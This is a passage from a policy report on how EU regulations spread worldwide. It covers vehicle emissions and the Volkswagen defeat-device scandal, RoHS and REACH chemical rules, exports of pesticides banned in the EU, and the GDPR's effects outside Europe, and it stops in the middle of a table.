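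The export result is good evidence of de jure spread, but it doesn't show that lobbying by exporters caused it. A government that wants a car industry may tighten its emissions standard and promote exports as parts of the same plan. Perkins and Neumayer used earlier years' exports to explain later standards, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also scored countries on their laws rather than their measured emissions, so a country with a Euro 4 law got a 4 whether or not anyone enforced it.

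Some evidence suggests that stricter emissions standards brought new technology into the countries that adopted them. Dechezleprêtre, Neumayer and Perkins (2015), in *Environmental regulation and the cross-border diffusion of new technology*, estimated that tightening a country's standard by one Euro level increased the inflow of foreign patents for emissions control by around 14%.

*EU effect* (2016), a paper in the European Commission's research repository, makes the stronger claim that carmakers exported Euro-standard cars whatever the law in the destination country. It credits emission standards and their spread through trade with cutting the world's fine-particle emissions by more than 60% since the 1990s. That figure comes from comparing an emissions inventory with a scenario without the standards, so it depends on assumptions about which cars people would otherwise have driven. Perkins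 and Neumayer give reasons to expect a smaller effect abroad. Carmakers often share a basic engine across markets but fit the catalytic converter each country requires, because better ones cost more. Advanced exhaust treatment also needs cleaner fuel than many countries sell.

### Passing in the laboratory

To certify a car, testers put it on rollers indoors and drive it through a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments collect the exhaust. This makes results comparable between cars, but it leaves out hills, hard acceleration, air conditioning and bad weather. Carmakers also know the schedule in advance.

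The diesel limit for nitrogen oxides fell from 250 milligrams per kilometre under Euro 4 to 180 under Euro 5 and 80 under Euro 6. Carmakers could meet it by feeding some exhaust back into the engine, storing the gases in a trap, or injecting urea to break them down. Each method has drawbacks, and Thiruvengadam (2019), an engineer at West Virginia University, describes balancing the limits against engine costs, running costs and warranty claims. Engineers can do this by setting the emissions controls to work well at the speeds and temperatures used in the test and less well at others.

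Researchers could measure how often this happened by attaching portable instruments to the tailpipe. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, collected results from 97 road trips in 15 recent diesel cars, covering more than 6,400 kilometres in total. *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* (Franco, Posada Sánchez and colleagues, 2014) reported that the cars emitted 7.1 times the Euro 6 limit on average. That is about 570 milligrams per kilometre, more than three times the older, looser Euro 5 limit. Much of it came out in bursts of a few seconds, mostly during ordinary driving such as climbing a hill, joining a motorway or pulling away from a stop.

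Fifteen cars are a small sample, but data from roadside sensors that measure the exhaust of passing traffic supported the same conclusion. The TRUE Initiative's *Determination of real-world emissions from passenger vehicles using remote sensing data* (2018) found almost no reduction in diesel cars' nitrogen oxide emissions between Euro 2 and Euro 5.

The Euro standards were not entirely theater, because the same cars also had low carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions on the road. The Euro 6 nitrogen oxide limit was achievable too, since the best of the 15 cars averaged almost exactly that level in ordinary driving, while the worst emitted 25 times as much.

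### The Volkswagen case

The ICCT also paid West Virginia University to test three diesel cars that met American limits, which were stricter than Euro 6. According to Thiruvengadam, the university asked for about $194,000 and received about $69,000. The engineers drove the cars on Californian motorways, in city traffic and up a mountain road, and drove one of them nearly 4,000 kilometres to Washington State and back. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) labels the three Vehicles A, B and C. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) later confirmed that the two that performed worst were Volkswagens.

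Nitrogen oxides, in milligrams per kilometre:

| Diesel cars | Limit | Laboratory result | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a trap (Vehicle A) | 43 | 22 | About 650 to 1,500 |
| Volkswagen with urea injection (Vehicle B) | 43 | 16 | About 215 to 860 |
| Average of the ICCT's 15 cars | 80 (Euro 6) | – | About 570 |

The California Air Resources Board (CARB) ran both Volkswagens through the official test in its own laboratory, and they passed easily. Cold engines could not explain their higher emissions on the road, because the engineers had warmed up the cars before the road tests, and exhaust treatment normally works better when warm. Vehicle C stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit. Thompson and colleagues warned against drawing conclusions about any other cars.

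CARB began to investigate together with the EPA. The agencies had strong leverage because no new car can be sold in the United States without an EPA certificate, and the EPA cannot certify a car with a *defeat device*, which weakens the emissions controls in normal driving. They demanded an explanation. Volkswagen admitted on 3 September 2015 that its cars contained defeat devices, according to a letter that CARB (2015) later sent the company.

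The agencies made the case public on 18 September. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* describes software that detected the official test and fully turned on the emissions controls only during it. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that Volkswagen had given three generations of cars a second set of engine settings meant only for certification.

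The first notice covered about 482,000 American cars with 2.0-litre engines. CARB then ran larger Audi and Volkswagen models through driving schedules that their software would not detect as tests, and found the same behaviour. In November Volkswagen told the EPA that all its American 3.0-litre diesels since 2009 had a defeat device, and the American total rose to about 590,000, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen put the worldwide number at about 11 million.

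In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil claims, on top of earlier settlements. If cheating had saved a hypothetical $300 on each of the 590,000 cars, the total saving would have been $177 million. With penalties of $4.3 billion, cheating would have been profitable on average only if the chance of being caught was below about 4%. The chance may have seemed that low while regulators kept repeating a test that the software could recognise.

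### Excess emissions in eleven markets

Volkswagen's software accounts for only part of the gap between laboratory and road emissions. *Impacts and mitigation of excess diesel-related NOx emissions* (Anenberg, Miller, Minjares and eight co-authors, 2017) estimated the whole gap for cars, vans, lorries and buses in eleven markets with about 80% of the world's diesel vehicle sales. It combined road tests with models of how pollution spreads and affects health. In 2015 diesel vehicles in these markets emitted 13.1 million tons of nitrogen oxides. They would have emitted 8.6 million tons if they had performed on the road as they did in official tests.

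Anenberg and colleagues linked the excess emissions to about 38,000 premature deaths that year. The ICCT's *New study quantifies global health, environmental impacts of excess nitrogen oxide emissions* lists 11,500 of these deaths in the EU, 10,700 in China, 9,400 in India and 1,100 in the United States. These figures are modelled because individual deaths can't be traced to exhaust, and they would change under different assumptions about how strongly ozone or fine particles affect health.

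Lorries and buses produced 76% of the excess emissions. In the United States they did ten times as much harm as diesel cars, which implies that excess emissions from all diesel cars, including Volkswagens, caused about 100 of the 1,100 deaths there. The Volkswagen case therefore exposed the problem in a country where diesel cars did relatively little damage. In the EU, where diesel cars were much more common, cars and vans caused about six in ten of the deaths.

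### Illegal software and lawful optimisation

A car can emit far more on the road than in the laboratory even if it has no software that detects the test. The ICCT lists other causes, including engine settings, broken equipment, poor maintenance, tampering by owners and weak test procedures. Volkswagen's software created a gap between policy and practice, whereas a car that passes an unrepresentative test without cheating follows the policy but doesn't achieve its purpose, which is called means–ends decoupling. Larger fines can deter cheating, but they don't affect lawful optimisation for the test because it carries no penalty, so legislators have to change the test itself.

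Something similar happened with fuel consumption, which was also tested in laboratories. VoxEU's *The welfare impact of emission standards on the EU automobile market* describes research by the economists Reynaert and Sallee, who found that the gap between official and on-road figures was small and stable for cars built before 2007, then grew to more than 50% on average for 2014 models. They conclude that about 65% of the improvement measured in laboratories since the EU introduced its policy was false.

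The law on defeat devices was less clear than it looked in 2015. The EU banned them but made an exception for those needed to protect the engine. Many cars reduced their exhaust treatment in cool weather, and their makers relied on that exception. In rulings from 2020 onwards, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the exception narrowly. It held that software that weakens emissions controls for most of the year in normal driving is illegal, even if it cannot recognise a test.

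The ICCT's *Reassessing NOx emissions from diesel cars* (2023) applied the court's definition to Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesels certified before on-road testing began. At least 77% of official tests of these cars showed "suspicious" emissions, which the ICCT takes as a sign of a probable defeat device. The ICCT inferred this from emission levels and did not inspect each car's software, so the finding does not prove that any given manufacturer broke the law. But much of what the industry had treated as lawful optimisation was probably illegal.

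### What on-road testing changed

Regulators responded by repairing cars already on the road and changing the test for new ones. In Britain, researchers checked whether Volkswagen's repairs worked using 23,000 roadside readings of Euro 5 diesels from 2012 to 2018. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell by 36% in its 1.6-litre cars, which got new software and a simple part, and by 30% in its 2.0-litre cars, which got only software. Other makes showed no such change. Since software alone reduced emissions in the 2.0-litre cars, their existing equipment could have cut emissions more from the start. But the repairs covered only one company's cars and left most of their emissions in place.

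Between 2017 and 2019, the EU phased in Real Driving Emissions tests, which supplement the laboratory test by measuring a new model's emissions on public roads with portable instruments. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. Roadside measurements in Edinburgh and Glasgow found that Euro 5 and early Euro 6 diesels emitted four to eight times their limits on average. The first generation to face the road test emitted about 60% less, but most of those cars still exceeded the laboratory limit.

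Later models improved further. *Detected or not?*, by Yang, Rushton and Tate, credits the road tests with a significant fall in diesel cars' emissions and examines whether roadside sensors can still detect nitrogen oxides from the newest diesels. By 2025, diesel cars' emissions were approaching the low levels of petrol cars, according to TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025), which stresses that the problem had involved every manufacturer.

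This suggests that the limit was strict enough to be useful once officials measured emissions on the road. Euro 6 had allowed 80 milligrams per kilometre since 2014, but the large fall in emissions came only after 2017. A country that copied the limit without the road test may therefore admit diesels that meet it only in the laboratory. China avoided some of this risk by adding on-road requirements to its version of Euro 6. Elsewhere, anyone can check whether diesels meet the limit on the road by repeating the West Virginia engineers' test, which used a set of portable instruments and three cars and cost about $69,000.

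## European chemical rules: restricted substances and registration files

The EU regulates hazardous substances in electronics much as it regulates car exhaust, with numerical limits that any well-equipped laboratory can check. The Restriction of Hazardous Substances directive (RoHS) has applied since July 2006. REACH, the EU's general chemicals law, came into force in 2007 and relies largely on files. A firm that makes or imports a chemical must send data on its dangers to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), and officials must read the file to judge whether the firm has done this properly. RoHS is therefore a performance standard, while REACH's registration duty is closer to a management-based rule.

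### Limits on lead and other substances in electronics

RoHS first covered lead, mercury, cadmium, hexavalent chromium and two families of brominated flame retardants. In 2019 it began to cover four phthalates, which soften plastic. Each substance may make up at most 0.1% of the weight of any *homogeneous material*, or 0.01% for cadmium. A homogeneous material, such as the solder in a joint or the plastic sleeve of a cable, is one that cannot be separated mechanically into different materials.

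This definition makes the limits much stricter than they look. A one-kilogram kettle with one gram of traditional solder is only 0.037% lead overall, but it is illegal because the solder itself is about 37% lead, or 370 times the limit.

Solder was the hardest material to change. The usual alloy of tin and lead melts at 183°C, while the common replacements, made of tin, silver and copper, melt at about 217°C. Manufacturers had to run their ovens hotter and buy circuit boards, chips and connectors that could withstand the heat.

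A firm that wanted to keep using leaded solder for customers outside Europe would have had to stock parts in two versions and keep lead out of shared equipment, since slight contamination can put a joint over the limit. A circuit board may carry hundreds of parts from dozens of suppliers, who sell the same parts to many other manufacturers. Making both leaded and lead-free products was expensive, but once a factory had converted, each lead-free unit cost only slightly more. Large electronics makers mostly switched their whole product ranges around the time the directive took effect.

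The switch to lead-free parts reached even firms that didn't want it. RoHS doesn't cover military and aerospace equipment, and the makers of this equipment distrusted the new materials, partly because pure tin coatings can grow "whiskers", hair-thin crystals that cause short circuits. As component makers stopped offering leaded versions, some of these firms had to buy lead-free parts and re-coat them with leaded solder. This is strong evidence of de facto spread, because customers willing to pay for leaded parts often could not get them.

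Other governments wrote similar limits into law. Since 2007, California has banned the sale of televisions, laptops and some other devices with screens if their heavy-metal content would bar them from sale in the EU. South Korea adopted limits in 2008, and India's took effect in 2014.

China's 2007 version at first required only labels. Manufacturers had to print a table of the parts that contained restricted substances and state how many years the product would be safe to use. Binding limits applied only to products on a government list, and the first list, which covered 12 product types including phones and refrigerators, took effect in 2019. Many phones sold in China before then probably had lead-free solder anyway, because they came off the same production lines as phones for Europe.

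### Cheap gadgets that fail the test

Compliance looks worse in market surveillance. The European Commission's *Electronic products tested for hazardous substances* describes a 2025 campaign in which authorities from 13 countries tested 173 products with an average price of €10, mostly gadgets such as fans, torches and speakers. About half (86) exceeded at least one limit. Inspectors found too much lead or cadmium in the solder of 82 samples and too much plasticiser in the soft plastic of 51. About 71% of the products bought online failed, compared with 36% of those from shops.

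An earlier campaign produced almost the same result. According to ECHA's *REF-10 project report* (2023), 164 of the 329 electrical products that inspectors checked for RoHS compliance in 2022 failed. Products made within the European Economic Area failed about as often (52%) as those made outside it (47%), so imports were not the whole problem. In both campaigns the authorities chose what to test and had reason to choose suspicious goods, so the results don't mean that half of all electronics in Europe are illegal.

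The 2025 campaign also shows that correct paperwork is weak evidence of compliance. Manufacturers must put a CE mark on a product to declare that it meets EU law. Inspectors found faulty markings or documents on 41 of the 173 products, and 91 products failed either that check or the laboratory test. So 50 of the 86 products that failed in the laboratory had passed the paperwork check. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Inspection of Home Electronics 2025* similarly found that 83% of the products that exceeded RoHS limits carried the CE mark. The agency adds that the substances pose no acute risk to users but contribute to people's total exposure.

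The shared supply chain led large manufacturers to change, but it has less influence on a small workshop that solders by hand and finds leaded solder easier to use. Such a workshop can sell to Europeans through a website with little risk of punishment. In the 2022 campaign, inspectors found that 39 of 50 products from "drop-shipping" sellers, who pass orders to a supplier without holding stock, broke one of the chemical laws they checked. Across all 434 illegal products, authorities most often responded with written advice. They imposed fines in 18% of cases and no sanction in 53%. After the 2025 campaign, they withdrew 70 products from the market or banned their sale, according to JACOP's *Les gadgets ménagers courants contiennent-ils des substances dangereuses* (2026), a leaflet from the EU's joint product-testing programme.

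All of these tests took place in Europe, so they did not measure how much lead the same kinds of gadget contain in countries with no limits. The argument that products changed worldwide therefore depends mainly on how the industry buys its parts.

### Registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction

REACH is named after the law's four stages. The first, *registration*, applies to anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year, and the amount of safety data required rises with the tonnage. Firms that deal in the same chemical normally register jointly, and one of them submits the shared data. A manufacturer outside the EU can appoint a representative in the EU to register for it.

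*Evaluation* is the checking stage. ECHA examines whether files contain the required data, and national authorities investigate particular chemicals that worry them.

*Authorisation* begins with a candidate list of "substances of very high concern", such as those that cause cancer or persist in the environment. The EU moves some of these to a second list and sets a date after which firms may use them only with permission for a specific purpose. *Restriction* is a direct ban or limit, for example on cadmium in jewellery.

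Restriction and authorisation give foreign manufacturers very different incentives. A restriction can cover imported goods, so a foreign jeweller must remove cadmium to sell in Europe. Authorisation governs the use of a substance within the EU, so a factory elsewhere can generally treat a part with a substance on the authorisation list and ship the finished part to Europe. A European competitor would need permission to treat the part the same way.

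### How complete the registration files are

Researchers at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) carried out the most systematic studies of whether firms had submitted the required data. *REACH Compliance* (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2015) screened 1,814 files on chemicals made or imported in quantities of at least 1,000 tonnes a year. It covered eight *endpoints*, which are properties or effects a firm must supply information on, such as damage to fertility or toxicity to aquatic life. In 58% of the files, at least one endpoint did not meet the requirements. Only one file passed on all eight, and the researchers could not determine from the screening whether the remaining 42% complied. Two frequent faults were tests on a material that did not match the registered chemical and studies that did not follow the official guidelines.

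Only one of the 1,814 files passed on all eight endpoints, but this result makes the files look worse than they were. If each endpoint had an independent 50% chance of passing, only about 7 files would pass on all eight. Most of the failing files fell short on just one or two endpoints.

Two later reports examined cases in which a firm had argued that it did not need a test or had supplied substitute data. Oertel, Maul and colleagues (2017) found that 12% to 61% of the first set of files, depending on the endpoint, lacked essential data or needed amendment. Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020) studied chemicals in the 100 to 1,000 tonne range, screening 2,053 files and checking a random 500 more thoroughly. On average, 45% of the entries in those 500 files met the requirements, 24% did not, and 31% were inconclusive. Entries on aquatic toxicity failed in 46% of the files, so at least that share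 had some deficiency.

Standard studies of the registered chemical supported only 12% of the entries in the wider screening. Many firms relied instead on *read-across*, the use of results from a similar chemical. This is lawful if the firm justifies it, and it serves REACH's aim of testing on animals only as a last resort. The researchers accepted 61% of the read-across cases. But they judged waivers and substitute data mostly by formal criteria, without assessing their scientific quality, so some of the entries counted as compliant may also be inadequate.

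The gaps matter because authorities use these files to decide which chemicals need tighter control. For reproductive toxicity, only 14% of the entries met the requirements and 76% remained undecided. Yet harm to reproduction was one of the main reasons for adding chemicals to the candidate list of dangerous substances between 2021 and 2025, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations*, a consultancy's summary of the agency's review. A registered chemical can therefore stay off the list because nobody has produced the data that would put it there.

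### What happens after a failed check

ECHA's own checks have found even higher failure rates. By the end of 2013, 69% of more than 1,000 checked files had fallen short, an agency official reported in BfR's *Data Availability in REACH Registrations*. In 2016 the agency made 183 new checks and asked for more data 168 times, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). Kennedys' *ECHA guidance on rectifying information gaps in dossiers* gives figures of 81% for 2019 and 88% for 2020. ECHA generally picks files it already suspects, according to the law firm, so the German random sample is a better guide to ordinary files.

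When a file fails a check, ECHA issues a decision that lists the missing information and sets a deadline. After the deadline it checks again. If the firm still hasn't complied, ECHA can send a statement of non-compliance and ask national authorities to act, but it cannot fine the firm. In the meantime the firm can usually keep selling the chemical.

In 2014 ECHA carried out 282 follow-up checks, and in 72% of them the firm had supplied the information the agency wanted, up from 64% the year before. ECHA sent 44 statements of non-compliance. CHEManager's *ECHA publishes REACh Evaluation Report 2014* adds that in 30 cases firms provided the information after national authorities became involved. Most firms whose files ECHA found deficient eventually supplied the information, which suggests that more checks would produce better files.

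Originally, ECHA had to check only 5% of the registration files in each tonnage band. The European Commission (2019) proposed raising the minimum to 20%, and member states agreed unanimously. From 2021 to 2025 the agency evaluated over 10,000 files and demanded 6,693 further pieces of information in 1,198 decisions. CIRS Group reports that many files still had substantial gaps and that the agency had a backlog of follow-up work.

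### Substances withdrawn and their replacements

REACH's restrictions resemble RoHS limits in that inspectors can test a product for the substance. The 2022 campaign did so for several laws at once:

| Substance and product | Law | Products tested | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in electronics | RoHS | 325 | 160 |
| DEHP, a phthalate, in electronics | RoHS | 265 | 42 |
| Dichloromethane, mostly in paint strippers | REACH | 40 | 19 |
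| DEHP in toys | REACH | 330 | 46 |
| Cadmium in jewellery | REACH | 459 | 55 |
| HBCDD, a flame retardant | Persistent pollutants regulation | 85 | 1 |

Apart from lead and dichloromethane, most of the products complied. The table doesn't show how many would have contained these substances without a rule. Measurements in people help fill that gap for phthalates. Urine samples that German researchers have collected from students since the 1980s show that exposure to DEHP and a related phthalate, DBP, has fallen, while exposure to newer plasticisers such as DINCH has risen. The decline began before REACH's 2015 authorisation deadline for DEHP, so it is partly due to earlier toy bans and hazard labels.

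Authorisation has ended the use of some substances in European factories. No firm applied to go on using musk xylene, a fragrance ingredient, or BBP, another phthalate. Nearly 90% of the roughly 230 applications that ECHA received between 2021 and 2025 concerned chromium(VI), which RoHS also restricts. A lack of applications doesn't prove that firms found safer substitutes, because some production may have moved to countries that don't require authorisation.

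Firms have sometimes replaced one hazard with another. From 2020, the EU restricted bisphenol A, which disrupts hormones, in the thermal paper used for till receipts. None of the thermal paper in the 2022 campaign failed, but many paper makers had switched to bisphenol S, a close chemical relative. ECHA added bisphenol S to the candidate list in 2023 because it too harms reproduction and disrupts hormones. Many makers of plastic casings replaced decaBDE, a flame retardant that RoHS restricts, with DBDPE. ECHA added DBDPE to the candidate list in 2025 because it persists in the environment and builds up in living things.

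These replacements are examples of means–ends decoupling, since firms obeyed the rule but part of the danger remained. They are also predictable when regulators restrict substances one at a time, because the cheapest replacement is often the chemical most like the restricted one. Regulators can avoid this by restricting a whole family of chemicals. The EU is considering this for PFAS, a group of thousands of highly persistent chemicals used in products such as non-stick pans and waterproof clothing. According to CIRS Group, assessing that proposal has taken more work than any previous restriction.

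### Banned pesticides made for export

Pesticides are the clearest counterexample to the idea that firms apply European rules worldwide. The EU approves them under separate legislation. When it bans one, farmers in the EU must stop using it, but factories there may generally keep making it for export from the EU.

In 2024, EU companies notified authorities of plans to export pesticides containing 75 chemicals banned in the EU, according to Unearthed's *EU banned pesticide trade expands despite promises to end it* (2025), which reports on a joint investigation with the Swiss campaign group Public Eye. The destinations included 71 low- and middle-income countries. Public Eye's *Sharp rise in EU export trade in banned pesticides* puts the total at almost 122,000 tonnes, up from 81,000 in 2018. Excluding the United Kingdom, which was by far the largest exporter in 2018, the EU's exports more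 than doubled over that period.

Companies have to declare these shipments in advance under a system called "prior informed consent", as Chemistry World's *EU export of pesticides banned in bloc continues to increase* explains. The totals therefore measure planned exports, which may differ from actual shipments. Production also may not have risen as much as the totals. Unearthed attributes the surge to newly banned chemicals, and if a factory was already exporting a pesticide when the EU banned it, the same shipments begin to count as banned exports. In that case, the ban may change little for the factory.

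The cost of making different products for different markets explains the contrast with solder. A manufacturer that sold leaded electronics abroad would have needed duplicate parts and production lines. A pesticide manufacturer already has a plant that makes the product and can keep running it for foreign buyers, so nothing in the production process forces it to sell Brazilian farmers only what it can sell French ones.

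Manufacturers reply that farmers elsewhere grow different crops in different climates and face different pests, so a product not needed in Europe may be useful in the tropics. They also say that importing countries have their own regulators, and that if European plants stopped production, competitors in China or India would take over the trade. The first point is persuasive when a pesticide lacks EU approval because nobody in Europe needed it. It is much weaker for chemicals that the EU banned for harming health, because a substance that damages a fetus does so in any climate, and farm workers in hot countries may find protective clothing harder to wear. The point about competitors is a serious objection to using an export ban to reduce worldwide use, but it is not evidence that the exports are safe.

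In 2020 the European Commission promised to end the practice and planned to propose a law by the end of 2023. Human Rights Watch's *The EU's Double Standard on Toxic Pesticides* (2025) reported that, almost two years after that deadline, progress had halted. France has banned such exports since 2022, but its law did not cover active ingredients shipped on their own. In October 2025 the European Parliament question *Exports of chemicals banned in the EU* (2025) asked which legal tool the Commission would use to stop the trade before the second quarter of 2026. It also asked whether the exports conflicted with the Commission's promise of stronger action on residues of banned pesticides.

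### The abandoned revision and the copies abroad

The Commission had also planned to revise REACH. According to the Council of the EU, the revision was supposed to improve the quality of registration files and the compliance of imports, among other things. In September 2025 the Commission's internal scrutiny board rejected a first draft. According to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), Commissioner Jessika Roswall told the European Parliament on 27 April 2026 that no proposal would follow. She said that firms needed legal certainty and that this was the wrong time to reopen the law.

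SCI's *EU REACH regulation* reports that the Commission instead intends to simplify REACH through committees that work out how to apply it, and to strengthen checks at borders and on the market. The German chemical industry association welcomed the decision and called for less bureaucracy. Members of the Commission had met industry 93 times and civil society 14 times, according to a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory cited in the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended*.

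The EU has continued to adopt restrictions under the existing law, with 11 adopted since 2022 and 6 more in the final stages by July 2026, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). Roswall said in April that the PFAS proposal could still come by the end of the year.

Several governments have copied REACH's basic design. South Korea's version, in force since 2015, requires manufacturers and importers to register chemicals and submit more safety data for larger tonnages. Like REACH, it provides for joint submissions and representatives for foreign manufacturers. At first it required registration of only 510 existing substances, but an amendment extended the requirement to all existing chemicals above one tonne a year, with deadlines up to 2030. Turkey adopted a close copy in 2017 and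 has since postponed its registration deadlines.

A country can copy the duty to register more easily than it can obtain the data. The firms that paid for the European studies own them, so a company that registers the same chemical in another country may have to buy the right to use them. The United Kingdom, which kept REACH as national law after leaving the EU, let firms carry over their existing registrations and supply the full data later. At the end of 2025, most British files still held little data. HSE, the regulator, reports in *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* that officials therefore concentrated their checks on chemicals that had no EU registration before 2021. They completed 13 checks that year, 6 of which led to draft decisions.

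## Whether firms gave people outside Europe the GDPR's protections

Privacy is a hard test for the Brussels effect, although many people cite it as the best example. A website can detect roughly where its visitors are and treat them differently, whereas a circuit board made without lead is lead-free wherever someone buys it. In spring 2018, shortly before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, Google and Facebook rewrote their privacy policies to comply with it and applied the new versions worldwide. Researchers have since examined whether other companies did the same and whether anything changed besides the wording.

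### What the law requires and whom it covers

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground to collect or use personal data, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" that makes the use necessary. Consent counts only if the company has clearly described each use, and people can withdraw it at any time. They can also ask for a copy of their data, have mistakes corrected, have data deleted when the company no longer needs it, and take their data to a competitor. Companies should collect no more than their purpose requires.

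Earlier EU law contained many of the GDPR's protections, but each country set its own maximum fine, and these ranged from €12,000 to €600,000. The GDPR raised the maximum to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The United States has no equivalent federal law. American companies can mostly use personal data as they like if they describe their practices accurately, except in a few fields such as credit reporting and a few states such as California.

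Whether the GDPR applies depends on where both sides are, as Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, set out:

| | Company in the EU | Company outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| **Person in the EU** | Applies | Applies if the company targets or monitors people in the EU |
| **Person outside the EU** | Applies | Does not apply |

An American who uses a French website has the GDPR's protection by law. Better treatment can count as de facto spread only when both the person and the company are outside the EU.

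A company with a European branch must follow the GDPR when it handles data in connection with that branch's business, but in 2018 courts had issued few rulings on how far this extended. Some firms may have given Americans the GDPR's protections because they weren't sure whether the law required it.

### What privacy policies promised

Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019. Popular American sites run from outside the EU made up 357 of them, and the rest were sites for German or British users. Between April and July 2018, the average American policy grew by 16.7% and the average European one by 59.6%. The GDPR could have influenced any website, so the study had no unaffected comparison group, but the timing makes other causes unlikely. American policies grew more than ten times as much in the two weeks around when the law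 took effect as in any two weeks outside May and June.

Because a longer policy may give Americans no new protections, the study also included a manual check of the policies of 150 American and 96 European sites. Each policy got one point for each of nine GDPR requirements it met, seven of which were rights that people can use against the company. By October 2018 the European sites averaged 6.13, up from 1.57 in April. The American sites averaged 2.98 for European visitors and 1.23 for American ones. Of the 150 American sites, 52 met more than half of the requirements for Europeans, but 10 did so for Americans.

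Frankenreiter concludes that most American services treat Europeans and people outside Europe differently, but the hand-coded figures clearly support this only for sites that strengthened their protections. Most of those 70 sites kept some of the improvements for Europeans. Of the 150 policies, 58 promised Europeans more. The other 92 promised both groups the same, but at least 82 of those gave neither group more than half of the GDPR protections examined.

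The figure of 58 also excludes companies that wrote a separate policy for Europe. Amazon changed the policies on its European sites three days before the GDPR took effect but did not change its American policy. Frankenreiter had both the American and European policies for 67 services. For 33 of them, the share of new text was at least five percentage points higher in the European policy.

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) appear to find the opposite in *Filling the Void*. They hand-coded the privacy policies on firms' American and European websites and found that 75% of the firms used the same policy on both. The sample was 177 firms, according to *Catching Spills*, NYU Law's interview with the two researchers. In it, Marotta-Wurgler says that firms were more likely to offer Americans the protections that were cheaper to provide.

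### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of "the same policy". Pinterest showed American and European users the same text, which listed the rights to see, correct and delete data. But it introduced the list with "If you're an EEA user, you can", so only users in the EEA (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had those rights. Frankenreiter coded such a policy as unequal, whereas a comparison of wording would count it as identical.

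Both findings could therefore be true of the same companies. Suppose 75 of 100 firms use one policy everywhere and the other 25 have a separate, more protective policy for Europeans. If 35 of the 75 reserve some rights for Europeans within their single policy, then 60% of the firms treat Europeans better, even though 75% use one policy for everyone.

Reserving rights for residents of particular places may also make a privacy policy harder to use. Brackin (2026), in *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier*, documents how companies put important disclosures in sections addressed to those residents. Other readers may skip these sections because they seem irrelevant, although Brackin has not yet measured whether they do.

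The samples also differ. Frankenreiter's 67 pairs include only services that already ran a separate site for Europeans, which makes them more likely to treat Europeans and others differently. The larger American sample includes sites that did little business in Europe and so had little reason to change anything. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis studied firms with websites for both markets.

A count of websites also gives a small site the same weight as Google. According to Frankenreiter, four of the five biggest online services adopted a global policy, so the share of Americans covered by an improved policy was probably much larger than the share of sites that improved theirs.

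Frankenreiter's coding is more useful than Marotta-Wurgler and Davis's work to an American who wants a company to delete their data, because it records who can use each right. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis provide good evidence that European wording spread, but NYU Law quotes Davis as saying that many American policies still fell short of the GDPR. Compliance was also imperfect in Europe.

### Fewer connections to outside companies

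A privacy policy is a firm's promise, but anyone can observe some of what the firm does by loading its web page and recording which other companies the page contacts. A news site may fetch an advertisement from one company, a video from another and a visitor-counting script from Google. Each of these companies receives the visitor's internet address and can place a *cookie*, a small file that lets it recognise the same browser later, including on other sites that use its services.

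Peukert and colleagues tracked the outside domains that more than 110,000 websites contacted, from 12 months before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Websites cut the number of outside domains they contacted, including sites outside the EU with non-EU audiences, to which the law did not apply. The reductions were larger on less popular sites and for outside companies that said they collected personal data.

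This is stronger evidence of changed conduct than any policy text, but six months is a short time. The total number of outside connections dropped when the law took effect, then resumed rising at its earlier pace. Only the use of outside companies' cookies stayed lower throughout. An earlier version of the study, *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2020), also found a lasting rise in cookies that websites set themselves, so some tracking may have moved in-house. The 2022 paper acknowledges that fewer connections don't prove that companies collected less data.

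It is also unclear why sites beyond the law's reach changed. An owner with a few European visitors may have found it easier to remove a script for everyone than to write code that removed it only for those visitors. An owner who was unsure whether the GDPR applied might have removed the script as a precaution. An outside company may also have changed or withdrawn its service, which would have affected every site that used it.

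Even so, a study by Dabrowski and others, cited by Frankenreiter, found that many websites used cookies differently for people in the EU than for people elsewhere.

The law also had a side effect on competition. Peukert and colleagues found that Google gained significant market share in advertising and in visitor statistics. Google lost connections, but its rivals lost proportionally more. To use invented figures, if Google fell from 50 connections to 48 while its rivals fell from 50 to 40, its share would rise from 50% to about 55%. Fewer companies may then have received data about a given visitor, and a larger share of that data may have gone to Google, which already had the most.

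### Asking companies for their data

Researchers can also test firms' conduct by using one of the rights. In *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests*, Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues (2021) had nine people in Canada and eight in the EU write to airlines and social media companies. The participants requested a copy of their data and asked where it came from, why the company used it, who had received it and how long the company would keep it. They sent 80 requests in April and May 2018, just before the GDPR took effect, and continued the correspondence for months afterwards.

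The researchers left out four requests that participants abandoned and judged whether each company had helped or obstructed the person. They then compared the results with two studies from 2013. The table shows how many requests received a helpful answer:

| Requests from | Sent to | 2013 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
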